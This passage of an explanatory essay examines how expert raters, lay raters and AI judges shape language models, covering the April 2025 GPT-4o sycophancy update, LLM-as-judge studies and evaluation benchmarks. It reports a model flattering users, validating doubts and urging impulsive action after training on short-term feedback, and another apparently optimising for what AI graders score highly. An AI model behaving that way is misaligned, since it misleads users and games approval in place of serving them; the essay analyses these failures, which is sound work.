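Real training falls short of this ideal, so the effect would be less extreme. But raising the share of raters who spot the error from 20% to 40% could still determine whether the model usually makes it.

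A reward model must also score answers no rater has seen, so it has to learn from patterns across many pairs. If most raters can check arithmetic but few can check drug doses, it may learn to reward accuracy in arithmetic answers and polished writing in medical ones. Pharmacists among the raters would choose the answers with the right doses, but their choices would have the same weight in training as everyone else's.

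### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. The blogger lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes the company as saying that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix, then withdrew the update within days.

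According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's tests on prepared requests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users trying the new version with those of other users. But some of its expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for. The company also had no test that tracked sycophancy before release.

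ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI explaining that it had to decide whether to hold back the update despite the good results. The company released it. The programmer Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI put the results of automated and A/B tests above its testers' impressions.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies as better, so asking more users would have measured the same preference more precisely. The preference may also have influenced the training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying that it trains models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can rate a flattering reply as soon as they read it, before any harm comes from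 acting on it.

Feedback may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

One correct warning from OpenAI's testers can't prove that companies should obey their experts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If one update in ten had a serious fault, and testers felt uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the others, they would raise concerns about 24 of every 100 updates. Only 6 of those 24 would be faulty. A one-in-four chance of a serious fault is too low to justify cancelling every such update, but high enough to justify spending a week finding out what the testers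 had noticed. If OpenAI had asked them for examples, it might have realised it needed a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to change its procedures. The journalist Franzen reports that it committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, and to giving more weight to the impressions of trained testers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy. The effect of these promises depends on what OpenAI does the next time the metrics look good but a few testers are uneasy.

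The testers were experts in how models behave, not in medicine or law. They seem to have used something like an editor's taste, since they noticed the tone was wrong before anyone had named the fault. The tone was a good clue to sycophancy because it was part of what was wrong with the advice.

### Experts, lay people and AI judges

Many developers now ask a language model to compare answers instead of asking people. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a judge agrees with experts. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field. Twenty lay people, ten in each field, and GPT-4 compared the same answers.

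| Who agreed with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts. The researchers suggest this may result from preference training, which they say relies mostly on lay raters for the leading models. A model that has learned what lay people like would reward the same qualities when it judges other models. The study's results are consistent with this explanation, but the study doesn't test it. GPT-4 and the lay raters may instead have agreed because both missed certain errors.

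The differences are also less certain than they look. All of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that each is a share of the 25 requests in a field. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed its agreement with the experts on only one request per field. Across both fields, it would have agreed with lay people on 40 of 50 requests and with experts on 31. Chance could produce a gap almost that large. The researchers report a much stronger statistical result, perhaps because they counted each person's choices separately.

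In explaining their judgements, experts objected to false or harmful statements that GPT-4, also acting as a judge, often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could take in. One psychologist said that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Lay people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also trusted longer explanations more, so AI judges and lay raters may both reward detail too much.

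Asking people what a good answer should contain shows more about how they differ than asking which of two answers is better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), experts, lay people and five language models wrote criteria for answers about nutrition and the teaching of mathematics. Experts mostly wrote criteria about facts, such as whether an answer would prevent a misconception or help the reader in the long term. Lay people cared more about the answer's layout and whether they could use it immediately. The models wrote low-level checks that an answer had followed the instructions.

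Experts, lay people and models all wrote criteria before and after seeing an answer. Afterwards, experts added criteria in response to errors and lay people in response to gaps, while the models did neither. The three groups' criteria also became more alike, because the criteria started to describe features of the answer itself. This could be a problem for a company that writes its standards after looking at a model's output. For example, if none of the answers about a diet mentions kidney disease, people may never think to require a mention of it. Experts often knew from the request alone what to require, so it makes sense to ask them before looking at any output.

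AI judges and experts also disagree about what counts as insight. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, compared two ways of having a model analyse a collection of documents. One was a single request, and the other was a longer procedure with prompts to bring out hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and argue against its own conclusions. The 758 documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

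AI judges from three model families scored the longer procedure between 8% and 32% higher than the single request, depending on the judge and the field. When judges from two of the families chose the better analysis without any scoring criteria, they picked the longer procedure's 96.2% of the time. Four human experts also compared the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single request's analysis because it was more concrete and kept closer to the facts. One preferred the longer procedure's for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

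Four people can't show what most surgeons or policy analysts would prefer. But if experts shared the AI judges' preference, and each had a 96% chance of choosing the longer procedure, the chance that three out of four would fail to choose it would be less than one in a thousand. So it's fairly clear that experts don't share the AI judges' near-unanimous preference.

The paper's explanation is that most of what specialist documents leave unsaid is what specialists already know. An answer that spells out these assumptions seems insightful to an AI judge but obvious to a hand surgeon. The assumptions may not be obvious to a medical student, so the AI judges could be rewarding something useful to newcomers. A company would have to know who its readers are before deciding that the judges are wrong.

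A model that learns to satisfy AI judges may also become worse at satisfying people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Mowshowitz finds the model very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and reports that user feedback was mostly negative. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish that AI graders caused the problem, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

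### Expert standards built into tests

Experts influence models through tests as well as training. A company that wants a high score on a test has a reason to improve whatever the test measures, so the standard experts choose for the test can affect the model even if no expert helps train it.

In OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's on tasks from their own occupation, without knowing which is which. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. This is stricter than checking whether the program runs, because a maintainer may reject working code that other people would struggle to read or repair. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

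Visual design is harder for a computer to check. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote short briefs for 403 award-winning posters, books, packages and other works, describing each work's purpose but not its appearance. Six image models then produced designs from the briefs. A judge scored every design, including the award winners, on originality, organisation, aesthetic quality, finish and how well it expressed its theme.

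A model called ArtArk narrowly beat the award winners overall, with 79.6 points to 78.3 on the posters and 80.7 to 80.3 on the other works. The other five models scored below the winners. All six scored lower than the winners on originality, by 6 to 16 points on the posters and 4 to 15 on the other works. They did much better on organisation, where every model beat the winning posters.

ArtArk leads overall when originality makes up 30% of the total score. The researchers calculate that it would fall behind the winners if originality counted for more than about 43% on the posters or 36% on the other works. Nothing in the designs determines the right percentage, and an award jury might reasonably choose a higher one.

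The larger weakness of this test is that a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the designs instead of a panel of designers. Experts contributed only by choosing the award winners, and GPT-6.1 Sol often disagreed with their choices. For example, it gave a prize-winning poster for a swimming parade in Vienna 67 points and ArtArk's version 82.5. The jury may have valued something in the poster that the judge missed, or the judge may have rewarded the tidy layout and clear lettering that image models produce easily. The test's code is also in an online repository named after ArtArk, which suggests a connection between the test and its winner. A panel of designers who didn't know the source of each design could settle most of these doubts by judging only a sample.

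### Judging research ideas

Some companies hope to have AI do much of the research on AI safety, which requires models that can tell a promising idea from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can do this, using research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

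Before any discussion, the researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68%.

Recordings of the discussions show that only some of this disagreement was about taste. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is closest to a difference in taste.

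To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 random guessers would score about 60% on average on 92 independent pairs. Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored close to it, so the newest models had not caught up with the researchers.

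Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs. This emphasis on answering the question resembles the nutrition study, where the models' criteria mostly checked whether an answer had followed instructions.

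Readers of a forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. One estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores and could also make the researchers' verdicts a better standard.

Scoring ideas by their results leads to a very different assessment of the models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open problems in AI research and let them design experiments, which a separate program carried out. It scored models by how little computing they needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts by a factor of 2.3, needing about 43% as much computing, at roughly a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The size of the lead is uncertain,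 since the confidence interval for the factor runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

The two tests measure different abilities. In TasteVal the problem is fixed and each experiment gives the model feedback, while in TASTE the model judges from a description whether a project is worth starting. They also use different standards. TASTE compares the model's choices with researchers' preferences, but if the proposals researchers prefer don't usually lead to better results, a model could disagree with them and still choose well. Carrying out a random sample of the TASTE proposals would show how well those preferences predict results. This would be expensive, but companies that plan to automate research will need to know anyway.

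### What lay raters add

Most chatbots serve lay people, and on some questions their judgement is the right standard. A dietitian can say whether a meal plan is safe for someone with diabetes, but the patient knows better whether they could follow it on a weeknight. Szymanski and colleagues' study of criteria cites research on teaching in which experts had blind spots about what learners would find difficult. The reason is much the same as with the surgeons, who didn't need to see assumptions that a student might need spelled out.

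Experts also cost more. In the 2024 study, each dietitian or psychologist received a $75 gift card for judging 25 pairs of answers, while lay people earned $12 an hour. A company that has to compare hundreds of thousands of answers can't easily send them all to specialists.

But hiring more lay raters doesn't always make up for their lack of knowledge. Suppose a company can hire nine lay raters for the price of one expert, and that 20% of lay raters spot an error, as in the earlier example. Each has a 44% chance of choosing the right answer, so a majority of the nine will choose it 36% of the time. One expert with an 80% chance of spotting the error would choose it 86% of the time. Lay raters may do better when the question is which of two explanations is clearer to a beginner. If each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of the nine will be right 73% of the time, while an expert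 who finds both explanations easy may do no better than guess.

Experts can share a bias too, and hiring more of them won't remove it. TASTE's ten researchers came from a single fellowship and a single research centre, so they may have learned the same views about which projects are worthwhile. A reward model trained on their choices would learn these views along with their knowledge. Using raters from different schools of thought would help, as would checking their judgements against results where there are any.

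In their earlier paper, Szymanski and colleagues proposed having AI judges eliminate the weakest models first, so that experts need to look only at the best ones. This saves money, but it could remove answers that experts would have liked. An AI judge that picked the longer analysis 96% of the time would almost never send the experts the plain one that two of the four preferred. The company could check for this by also sending the experts a few of the rejected answers.

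It may be safer to have experts judge first on questions where errors are serious. They would reject the polished wrong answer in the example, and lay raters would then choose between the plain right answer and a clearer version of it. The lay raters' preference for good writing would then teach the model to explain correct answers well, without rewarding the error. A single reward score would still average over all the raters, though, and OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o episode that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A nurse and a patient may need different answers to the same question about insulin, and raters can judge which answer is better only if they know who is asking.
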